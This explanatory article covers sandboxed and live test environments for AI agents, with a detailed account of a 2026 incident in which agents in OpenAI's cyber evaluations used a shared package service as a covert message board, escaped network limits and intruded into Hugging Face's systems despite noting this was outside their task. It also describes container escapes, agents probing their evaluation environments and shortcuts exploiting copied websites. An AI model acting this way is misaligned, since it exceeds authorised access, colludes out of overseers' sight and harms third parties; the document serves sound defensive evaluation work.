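# Sandboxed and live test environments for autonomous AI agents

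## What a test environment for AI agents is made of

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, change a database record, run a program or move a robot arm. Companies test agents before giving them real accounts or machinery, and government institutes test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. A test environment is everything the agent can observe and act on during a test, together with the controls and instruments around it. It can be as small as a program that imitates a payment service or as large as a fenced robot cell with real hardware inside.

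### Why questions and answers are not enough

An online shop might use an AI agent to sort its mail and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the harness, which is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, passes the message to the model. The model outputs a tool call to look up the order, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then outputs a call to refund $40, and the exchange continues until the agent has filed the message and stops. A run is one such attempt from start to finish. Its record, the transcript, consists of the messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's reasoning. These terms vary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for a transcript.

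The older kind of language model test consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. A tester could test the refund agent this way by giving it a complaint and the shop's policy, then grading its decision. That would measure whether the model understands the policy. But suppose two customers share a surname, and the agent opens the wrong order and refunds the wrong person. The database now marks that person's order as settled. When the same person later complains about a genuine fault, the agent finds a refund on file and rejects the claim. The second decision is reasonable given the records, but the agent's first mistake made those records wrong. A list of questions can't produce this error because every input is fixed in advance. Anthropic says agents are harder to test than chatbots for the same reason, since they modify the environment as they go and mistakes can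 propagate and compound.

What an agent reports can also differ from what it has done. It may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund, the tester therefore checks the agent's words and also whether the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. The tester uses the log to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. These checks require a ticket system and a payment record, though both can be imitations. A mock tool is often enough. It stands in for a real service, answering the agent and recording its call without changing anything outside the test.

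A test result depends on both the model and the harness, since a different harness can make the same model perform better or worse. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes agent tests from its best-practice document partly because they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the design of the harness and the configuration of the sandbox. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so testers repeat each task. A case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, with nine models attempting each of 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many of the transcripts are more than 10,000 words long.

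### The eight parts

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer the most complete inventory of what such an environment contains. The three researchers, all at Fujitsu Research of Europe, write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Their worked example is a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm, on a hardware-in-the-loop stand, which connects real controllers or devices to simulated surroundings. The table compares their robot with the refund agent.

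| Part | Refund agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| U, system under test | The model with its harness and instructions | The robot's deployed controller |
| E, environment | A copy of the mailbox and order database, with a mock payment tool | A model of the warehouse, plus a real gripper acting on a contained load |
| B, boundary | A closed network, and passwords that work only inside the test | A separate network segment and a guarded work cell |
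| C, controllable inputs | Complaints, order histories, tool failures | Object placements and injected delays |
| M, monitors | Logs of tool calls and database changes | Measurements of force, and the times of commands |
| I, interventions | A refund cap, a step limit, a stop command | A safety relay that trips when contact exceeds the permitted range |
| A, evidence | Transcripts, the final database, version numbers of model and harness | The traces, with controller version and gripper calibration |
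| R, residual risk | Complaints unlike any in the test; a real bank's delays and errors | Contact with people, which the stand does not represent; untested combinations of delay |

The boundary is in place throughout a run, whereas an intervention changes the course of the run after something has happened. The boundary doesn't have to enclose the whole system under test. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a design in which the testing software stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request, so that only the tool calls execute inside.

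C stands for everything the testers could vary, and Singh and colleagues distinguish it from the set of scenarios the testers ran. Even if a team can generate any order history, its result covers only the histories it tried. Evidence can also fail because supporting information is missing. A complete record of forces cannot support a claim about safe contact without the gripper's calibration file, and a refund transcript has a similar problem without the harness version.

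Residual risk, R, is the least settled of the eight. Singh and colleagues describe it as whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls, but in their robot example it consists of untested conditions. Leaks and gaps in coverage need different remedies, so testers would do well to record them separately. The definition as a whole is a vocabulary and a checklist, and the paper reports no new experiments with it. It helps expose omissions, and the paper builds on this with a rule that a claim about live use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs.

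### Benchmarks, simulators, ranges and twins

Singh and colleagues call all of S an "AI sandbox", and they include supervised trials in the real world. Computer security uses the word more narrowly, for an environment closed off so that a program's actions should not reach outside systems. That sense is more useful for agents. Related terms differ mainly in the conclusions they allow.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed protocol and scoring method. It allows a fair comparison of two agents that handle refunds, because both get the same complaints, but it doesn't show how either would handle other complaints or real customers' money. A simulator is a model of some part of the world where an agent can act repeatedly under varied conditions and at low risk. Its results can be applied to the real world only if someone has checked the model against real measurements.

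A testbed is lasting infrastructure on which engineers test many systems of one kind. It makes experiments repeatable, but the results are specific to the hardware, software, workload and timing of that installation. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for testbeds that support a realistic number of interacting agents, have high fidelity, are safe and reproducible, and produce conclusions that are valid outside the test. Combining realistic numbers with high fidelity is difficult because large populations of the most capable agents are expensive to run. The foundation suggests using smaller models as proxies, but researchers would need to validate them.

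A cyber range is a contained network of computers for practising and measuring attack and defence. It can record an intrusion into a water company's network in full detail, but it can show whether the pumps would stop only if it also includes the pumps or a sound model of them. A digital twin is a virtual model of a physical asset, updated with incoming data to match the asset. Engineers can use it to replay past operations and try out changes, but it can gradually stop matching the asset while still appearing current, and its data link gives an attacker another way in.

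Hardware-in-the-loop rigs expose faults in timing, wiring and device drivers that a pure simulation misses. The surroundings are still simulated, so these tests can't establish how the system will behave in the field. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises a limited trial. The regulator learns from the trial and the process is documented, but the arrangement provides no technical barrier, and admission is not evidence that a system works.

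Real projects combine these environments. For example, a supervised pilot may include a simulator that feeds a hardware rig on a cyber range. Adding an environment can fill a gap in the evidence, but connecting it to the others can also open a new path across the boundary.

### From recorded logs to live systems

Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the setting where the agent will be used, in the respects that matter to the claim being tested. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of fidelity in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*.

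The simplest test environments consist of recorded logs. The tester gives a model the transcript of an earlier run and asks whether the actions in it were safe. R-Judge, for example, is a collection of 569 such records. Because the model takes no action, these tests measure whether it can recognise a risk, but not how it would act in the same situation.

A more elaborate environment uses a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent requests a refund, the second model writes a plausible reply from the payment service, so nobody has to program one. ToolEmu pioneered this method, using GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks, and Li and colleagues count the remaining 31.2% as false positives. The imitated tools can also be inconsistent.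 A payment service must still report the right balance after ten refunds, but *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for the simulators, cites earlier work in which a model's accuracy fell as interdependent state changes accumulated.

Mock tools written as ordinary code keep their state between calls, so a refund issued at step four is still in the database at step nine. They are also quick and cheap to run. But building a reliable set takes substantial manual effort, as *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) points out, and real services fail in ways that their documentation does not list. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports a test of mock versions of 14 tools from the office software Lark. The researchers took 50 real interactions, half of them failures, put the mock tools into the same starting state and compared their replies with the real ones. Tools modelled on the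 documentation alone returned generic error messages. Tools modelled on the service's observed behaviour returned its specific error codes and scored roughly three times higher on two measures of textual similarity. The test covers one product and measures only wording, but an agent that plans its next step from an error message will plan differently if the message is wrong.

The fourth level runs real software in containers, which are packaged and partly isolated spaces on a computer. The refund agent would now use a real mail server and a real database program, though their contents may still be invented. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) observes that some benchmarks connect agents to real interfaces but construct the starting state artificially. Even in a real mail program, a mailbox with a dozen tidy messages is easier to work in than one with ten years of clutter, so the realism of the tools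 and the realism of their contents deserve separate descriptions.

The most realistic test is a live one, in which the agent's actions can affect real systems or people. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored certain credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The test cost roughly $1,000, and 97.5% of that was spent checking whether the review had finished, an expense that a benchmark of coding tasks would not have revealed. A live test can't be repeated exactly a year later, because the information on the internet will have grown.

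Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 are at the third level, which includes household simulators as well as mock tools. Four use containers, one uses a language model to imitate the environment, and one runs in a live environment.

### Isolation is a separate choice

Testers decide separately how real an environment is and how well it is closed off. Li and colleagues label their third level "sandboxed", which can lead readers to confuse the two.

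An artificial task can be run with real internet access. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved an exercise with the help of a solution posted online, and one for OpenAI's o3. In those runs, the score reflects skill at searching. Internet access can also let agents affect people outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The institute's security team began to discover this on 28 July 2026. Such conduct is called an out-of-scope action, a term that covers anything the testers did not authorise, whether or not it caused harm.

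The reverse combination is also possible. The warehouse robot's gripper is real but works inside a guarded cell. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude agents did serious engineering in a sandbox, writing a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. A shop could also run its refund agent in shadow mode, where the agent receives real customer mail, testers record the refunds it would have made without issuing them, and human staff deal with the customers.

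UK AISI's protocol treats isolation of the agent's tools, the host computer and the network separately, so an agent that can run any code may still have no internet access.

### What multimodal inputs add

A multimodal agent takes in images, screens, speech or sensor data as well as text. The environment has to supply each kind of input, and any one of them can be unrealistic even when the others are realistic. If customers may attach photographs of broken kettles, the test needs such photographs, including some that are dark, blurred or of the wrong kettle.

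Agents that work through a screen receive screenshots and send back mouse clicks and keystrokes. They need a whole working application, while a text-based agent needs only a function that returns an answer. Grading also has to check more than what appears on the screen. For tasks that change data, WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, checks the site's records to confirm, for example, that an order exists, because a confirmation page is weak evidence that the order went through. Kapoor and colleagues found in the work they surveyed that the tasks agents could sustain through a screen were ten to a hundred times shorter than those in text. A text-only test may therefore overstate what the same agent can do with the shop's actual software. Speech is rarer in published tests. One example is RealityTest, which UK AISI released in June 2026 to measure, in five languages and in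 both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

A sensor's imperfections are the most important thing to simulate. A camera blurs when the robot moves, and shiny packaging distorts the returns of a lidar, the laser device that measures distance. A simulator that supplies only clean images leaves out the conditions that cause the failure. Singh and colleagues require separate validation for each channel that a claim depends on, because a convincing picture of a gripper closing on a box is no evidence about the force it applies.

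## Isolating the agent from other systems

An agent that can run programs can reach anything its computer can reach, unless testers prevent it. A refund agent with a command line could delete the tester's files, read passwords stored on the same machine or message real customers. Testers usually guard against this by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, as UK AISI's open-source testing software Inspect does.

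### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose the refund agent needs to list the complaints in a folder. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, uses a similar file-listing tool as its example. The model outputs a request to list the files, with the folder's name. Inspect runs as an ordinary program outside the sandbox. It receives the request and starts the tool's code, which sends a single command into the sandbox. The sandbox executes the command and returns the list of files or an error message. Inspect passes this result to the model, which outputs its next request.

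Only the command runs inside the sandbox. The tool's own code and the scoring code run outside it, with the harness. A web search tool that sends its query from the harness therefore has internet access even when the sandbox has none. A tester who wants the agent offline has to check every tool as well as the sandbox's network settings.

A command's output also passes from the sandbox back to the harness. Inspect limits this output to 10 megabytes by default so that a runaway program can't overwhelm the harness, but even a short output can do harm. UK AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and it is considering defences.

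### Matching isolation to risk

UK AISI's protocol describes three kinds of isolation: tool, host and network. Tool isolation limits what the agent can attempt by restricting its tools. Host isolation protects the computer that runs the sandbox, along with the tester's files and any other tests on it. Network isolation protects anyone or anything the agent could otherwise reach over a connection, from the tester's internal systems to strangers on the internet.

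A refund agent that can only look up orders, issue mock refunds and send mock messages can't run code, so an ordinary container is probably enough. A coding agent needs a command line, so host isolation is important, but the agent may need network access only to a source of software packages. A hacking test needs strong isolation of both host and network, because it gives the agent a command line and machines to attack, and the testers have often switched off the model's usual safeguards.

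The toolkit covers this range with three plugins. Docker Compose sets up a few containers, Kubernetes manages larger groups of them, and Proxmox runs virtual machines for high-risk tests. At UK AISI, the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the risk choose the level of isolation case by case.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The options for host isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's operating system the agent's programs use directly. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and devices. Programs access these through system calls.

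A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine and a cap on memory and processor use. It starts quickly because, as KubeDojo's *Runtime Sandboxing* explains, there is no second operating system to boot. But all the containers on a machine share the same kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the agent's programs and the real one. It handles most system calls itself, whereas a simple filter would only permit or block them, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a program that presents imitation hardware. A microVM is a slimmed-down virtual machine.

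| Method | What the agent's programs share with the host | Main cost | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, and any folder or device the tester connects | Very little | A kernel flaw or a careless setting exposes the host |
| gVisor | The limited part of the kernel that gVisor itself uses | Slower work for programs that make many system calls | A flaw in gVisor, or in the part of the kernel it uses |
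| Virtual machine | The hardware and hypervisor, and anything the tester connects | Memory and processor time for another operating system | A hypervisor flaw, or a connection that gives too much access |

How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. In a small test by one practitioner, Zujkowski (2024), a web server handled 13% fewer requests per second under gVisor, and compiling the Linux kernel took 38% longer. For containers backed by a virtual machine, an example in KubeQuest's *Runtime sandboxing* reserves an extra 160 mebibytes of memory and a quarter of a processor core per container. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous runs would need about 156 gibibytes and 250 cores before any agent started work, which is a real expense but a small one compared with the cost of a serious breach.

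Configuration can matter as much as the isolation method. UK AISI found that advanced models can reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes when prompted to do so. Virtual machines can also be connected to the host. Docker says its microVM product has explicit connections to the host that include the project folder and an optional link to the user's login keys. Inspect blocks containers from having write access to host folders, because an agent that could write to even one folder might change the settings of later tests and give them more privileges.

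### Controlling the network

A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host but not the other systems the agent can reach. AWS Labs' *Agent sandbox* therefore treats the kernel boundary and the rules for outgoing traffic as separate guarantees.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs its tests on a platform built around Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a network that is closed by default, where a sandbox can reach only the other containers in its own run and the service that looks up their addresses unless someone adds a rule. Inspect's automatic settings also switch the network off, but a tester who supplies a settings file replaces them, and Docker's default allows outgoing internet traffic. For example, a tester who adds a mock mail server to the refund test could give the agent internet access by leaving out one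 line of the file.

Some tests need access to a few outside addresses, which an allow-list permits while blocking the rest. In METR's strict setting, requests to the listed sites usually go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted traffic. For ordinary sites, the proxy accepts requests to read a page but refuses uploads, so an agent can download code from GitHub but can't publish any there. METR points out that an agent could still send information out in the web address itself, and that a site may act on a request that appears only to read a page. Anthropic warns that the proxy in its own sandbox software by default relies on the site name supplied by the program inside the sandbox and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so the traffic may go to a different site from the one named.

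Agents that write software often need to install packages. Instead of giving them access to public package sites, an organisation can run a mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of the packages. A mirror that staff fill in advance needs no internet connection during the test. Many mirrors, however, download a missing package when an agent requests it. Such a mirror takes requests from agents and has internet access, so it is part of the sandbox's boundary and needs the same protection as the sandbox.

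Testers should also limit the credentials an agent can reach. On METR's platform, the harness reaches the model through a separate gateway with a short-lived token, never with the model provider's own key. No credentials for the model enter the sandbox, and the platform rejects any test configuration that contains a key. Any password the agent needs should work for only one run and expire when that run ends. Testers can cancel such a password without disturbing other runs and can tell from the logs which run used it.

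An agent can learn a good deal from even a nearly closed network. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that initially connected only to internal services for using language models, and asked it to find out where it was. It identified the institute and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. A single request to one of the services returned more than a thousand model names, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. Some tests are designed to give the agent internet access later, and it could then pass such details on.

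After each run, testers have to restore the environment so that the next run starts from the same state. Inspect creates a new sandbox for every sample (a single test case) and deletes it at the end. This removes what was inside the sandbox, but the next agent can still find a note left on a shared mail server or package mirror. Testers also have to reset those services or give each run its own.

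### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous requests, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

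Each run had its own container, and OpenAI's technical report says that the runs involved had no direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the containers to Artifactory, JFrog's package service. OpenAI hosted Artifactory itself, and it could fetch packages from the internet. Many runs shared the same Artifactory credential.

The runs were separate only as long as agents used the package service, Artifactory, just to install packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, note that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents could leave messages for each other using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

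Warning signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was training new models with the same infrastructure. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

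On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it brought the service down late on 4 July.

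The outage led responders to investigate more fully, and they found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though colleagues had seen it in May and June. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July with one package service still connecting the runs to each other and to the internet. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

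The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside its research systems on 19 July, and staff connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

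Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. By their count, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They describe these AI agents as often unreliable, so the categories they assign to the messages are less certain than the totals. They did not examine the training runs in May or how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts, so OpenAI is the only source for both.

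### When runs stop being independent

The message board damaged the measurement as well as the isolation, because testers repeat tasks on the assumption that each run is a separate attempt. With *n* independent runs and a success rate *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or five percentage points for 100 runs and a rate of 50%.

If the runs instead fall into groups of *m* that exchange information, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is

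*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs are about as informative as 18 independent ones, and the standard error rises to nearly 12 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has published the correlation for ExploitGym.

Communication can also shift the average score, which more runs won't correct. Agents on the board shared ways to cheat, and some with identical tasks formed teams, which could raise their scores. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. A score from such a run doesn't measure how an agent performs alone or how a team designed by the testers performs.

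Agents can also affect one another's runs. In July, agents replaced the copy of a test target stored in Artifactory with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded it, but a run that did would have attempted a task that another agent had altered. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Starting each run in a fresh container did not protect against either problem, because the altered copy and the keys were stored in the shared service.

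### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI announced strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity". From 20 July the company required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment and at first denied all outgoing network access. It blocked the environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment.

Under the longer-term design, high-risk runs can't reach the internet directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, the run can use a cached store. Independent sets of network rules apply at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain, and building tools to halt every run of a chosen evaluation at once.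 Several of these measures were still in progress when OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess them.

Removing the shared Artifactory service probably matters more than adopting microVMs. On 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outgoing network rules blocked it. It later got out through Artifactory, a route that stronger isolation around each run would have left open.

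### Escape or bad design

Early accounts described the incident as an escape. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the model "broke its way out of OpenAI's sandbox", and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the models "hacked their way out". The word "escape" could mislead, because OpenAI describes tool calls reaching other systems, not a model copying itself elsewhere.

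The escape reading does explain the agents' part in the incident. They found previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI closed one route they found another in about a day. They also got into Hugging Face's live systems, which a fault in OpenAI's sandbox can't account for. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task and carried on. The behaviour also varied with the agents' set-up, which the design of a sandbox doesn't explain. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the harness and instructions from Codex, its commercial coding product. Their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could then fall to less than 1% of the level with OpenAI's plainer research instructions.

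Bad design, on the other hand, explains where the agents got through and why so many could work together. The agents didn't need to break in to use the first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared place to write and a shared password for it. Giving each run its own read-only set of packages would have removed both the board and the route to the internet. The response was also poorly designed, which explains why two months of warnings changed so little. A critic quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* argues that not intending the model to go somewhere is no defence. This is fair, because a boundary has to hold whatever the agent attempts.

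The two readings differ on whether a better sandbox would have contained the agent. In July it probably would have, because the outgoing network rules worked until an agent bypassed them through the package service. Whether it would contain later models is less certain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls for changes to model behavior as well as stronger sandboxes.

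The design reading is more useful to someone building a test environment because it identifies things they can change, though the agents' skill still determines how much has to change. OpenAI says its old controls balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. If a sandbox is safe only while nobody finds a flaw in its package server, it becomes less safe as models get better at finding flaws, even if its configuration stays the same.

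## Building the simulated world

Testers have to fill a sealed sandbox with whatever the agent needs for its task. A refund agent needs customers and orders, and an agent that books travel needs airline websites. Testers can rarely use the real versions. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that builds practice environments for agents that operate computers, explains why this is hard for systems behind a login, such as email, banking and health records. Every attempt would write to a real account, nobody could reset the account between attempts, and testers would see the screen but not the data behind it. A rebuilt copy avoids these problems because the testers control its database, but it differs from the real system wherever its builders made mistakes or left something out.

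### Google's mirror dimension

Google's Chrome browser has a mode called auto browse, in which an agent visits sites, scrolls through pages and fills in forms for the user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the synthetic web of several thousand sites that Chrome's engineers use to test it. In one example, a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast. The user gives no web address, so the model has to work out that it should open www.youtube.com.

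The agent enters that address in a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window inside a gVisor sandbox. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches YouTube's servers and passes it to a local proxy, which answers with a synthetic site. The agent clicks and types as it would on the real site, and the synthetic site keeps track of what the agent has done. Google requires every run to start from the same clean state.

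The engineers could have put all the synthetic sites under one test domain, but the address alone would have suggested a test. Google wants to avoid this because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Instructing the agent to visit such an address had the same drawback.

Using the real address also meant that the proxy had to pass Chrome's certificate check. Chrome expects each site to present a certificate, a digital proof of identity, from an authority the browser trusts. The proxy had no such certificate for YouTube, so Chrome would have shown an error. Unencrypted connections would have triggered a "Not Secure" warning instead. The engineers set up their own certificate authority and installed it as trusted in the sandboxed browser, and the proxy uses it to issue certificates as the agent browses. To do this to an ordinary user, an attacker on the network would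 need administrator rights on the user's computer.

The sites also had to be convincing. Google found that agents often notice when pages are static or half finished. Building enough interactive sites by hand would have taken too long, so a person now describes only what a user should be able to do, and a team of AI agents builds the site. For a shop, a research agent might specify product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in a browser, click through it and check how forms handle invalid input, whether the code produces errors and how pages look on different screens. In Google's demonstration, one repair causes a new fault, which the critics send back.

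The critics compare each site with good web practice, which many real sites don't follow. A synthetic web that passes their inspection may therefore be easier to use than the real one, with fewer unlabelled buttons and broken forms. The site at YouTube's address comes from a written specification, not YouTube's own software. An agent that succeeds there can handle a site of that kind but might still fail on YouTube.

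### Copies of websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the simulated websites in *WebArena* from real open-source software. They examined about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose four common kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a system for managing a site's content. The code-hosting site, for example, runs GitLab. They filled the sites with data sampled from real ones but made up the user accounts, each with its own permissions and history.

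WebArena's sites run in Docker containers, and a script resets them to a fixed starting state. The reset undoes changes such as an edit to a user's biography, an example from *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), a paper on software for testing web agents.

Zhou and colleagues kept their copies off the live web partly to avoid CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. This makes comparisons fairer, but agents on the live web will meet them, and WebArena can't measure how they respond. The scores from 2023 are now of historical interest. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, and a group of computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. The students often failed because they misread the request or left part of it undone.

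Four sites are a small share of the web, so builders have since tried to copy sites in bulk. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual methods. Copies made with human help need separate engineering for every site. Generated copies can drift from the sites they represent. Recording a real site and replaying it preserves its appearance, but an agent can follow only the paths that were recorded.

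*WebHarbor* (2026) reduces the work by rebuilding only the pages, images and data that its tasks need. Coding agents build the copies, and people inspect the results and send back defects. The project covers 153 websites, the first 15 of them from WebVoyager, a live-web benchmark whose results became less reliable as the sites changed. Because the copies are incomplete, an agent that takes a sensible route the builders didn't foresee may reach a page that doesn't exist. The test then records a failure that wouldn't have happened on the real site.

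Xie and colleagues automated the whole process and rebuilt 244 sites from their real addresses. After they trained a small model on runs from these sites, its success rate on WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena, rose by 13.33 percentage points, so the rebuilt sites must have something in common with sites that other people built. But WebArena is also a copy, so the gain is weaker evidence about the live web.

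Now that builders can generate sites in bulk, the number of sites matters less than what each contains. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training, and it applies to testing too. The owner of a refund agent would learn very little from testing it on a hundred shops that have a working search box but no returns process.

### Whole desktops

Much office work moves between programs, for example from an email to a spreadsheet and then to a web form. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks, gives the agent a complete desktop, usually the Linux system Ubuntu, in a virtual machine. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), testers start a task by loading a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine with its files, open programs and window positions. Reloading it undoes everything the agent did, including changes the testers never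 thought to look for.

The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It uses real desktop programs, including the office package LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The builders made 31 websites to stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat. They collected or adapted many of the documents from real material. They also kept the details about each task's user consistent, so the dates and amounts in a bank statement agree with those in the user's emails and earlier expense claims.

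Tasks proposed by a language model had unrealistic documents and strung together unrelated operations. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners supplied only a small fraction, so the tasks may reflect what a capable outsider thinks an insurance clerk does.

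Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working. In one, the agent is processing purchase orders when a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the old rules, a fault that a static environment can't expose.

On a real operating system, accidents can also happen without anyone programming them. One agent noticed that its machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. A mock download tool with no disk behind it would have reported success.

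In June 2026, the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld. Longer tasks account for much of the gap, but the richer environment probably matters too, since agents scored lowest on tasks where they had to recover unstated facts or keep up with changes.

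The copied websites introduce errors of their own. Across 216 runs, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. Some of these shortcuts would also work on a real site. Others may exist only because a copy keeps data in the browser that a bank would keep on its servers. The builders search for such loopholes before release and warn that agents may learn to exploit them over time.

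The desktop isn't fully closed either, and some agents browse the open web during a task. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that live search results vary between runs, so a wrong outcome can't be attributed to the model alone. They recommend comparing models under fixed or replayable conditions.

### Simulated colleagues and users

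Workers also depend on colleagues for information that isn't in any file. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark by Xu, Song and colleagues, places the agent in an invented software firm. The firm uses real open-source software for code, files, project planning and chat, hosted on the testers' own servers. Language models play the colleagues, whom the agent can ask for information over chat. Testers restore the servers to a stored state between tasks, but they can't make a colleague answer in the same words each time.

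A simulated colleague or customer needs limits on what it knows. Suppose a language model plays the owner of the broken kettle and is told only that the kettle arrived on Tuesday with a cracked lid. The agent then has to ask for the order number and cope when the customer doesn't have it. If the model invents an order number instead, the agent will search for an order that doesn't exist, and the test will wrongly count this as the agent's failure.

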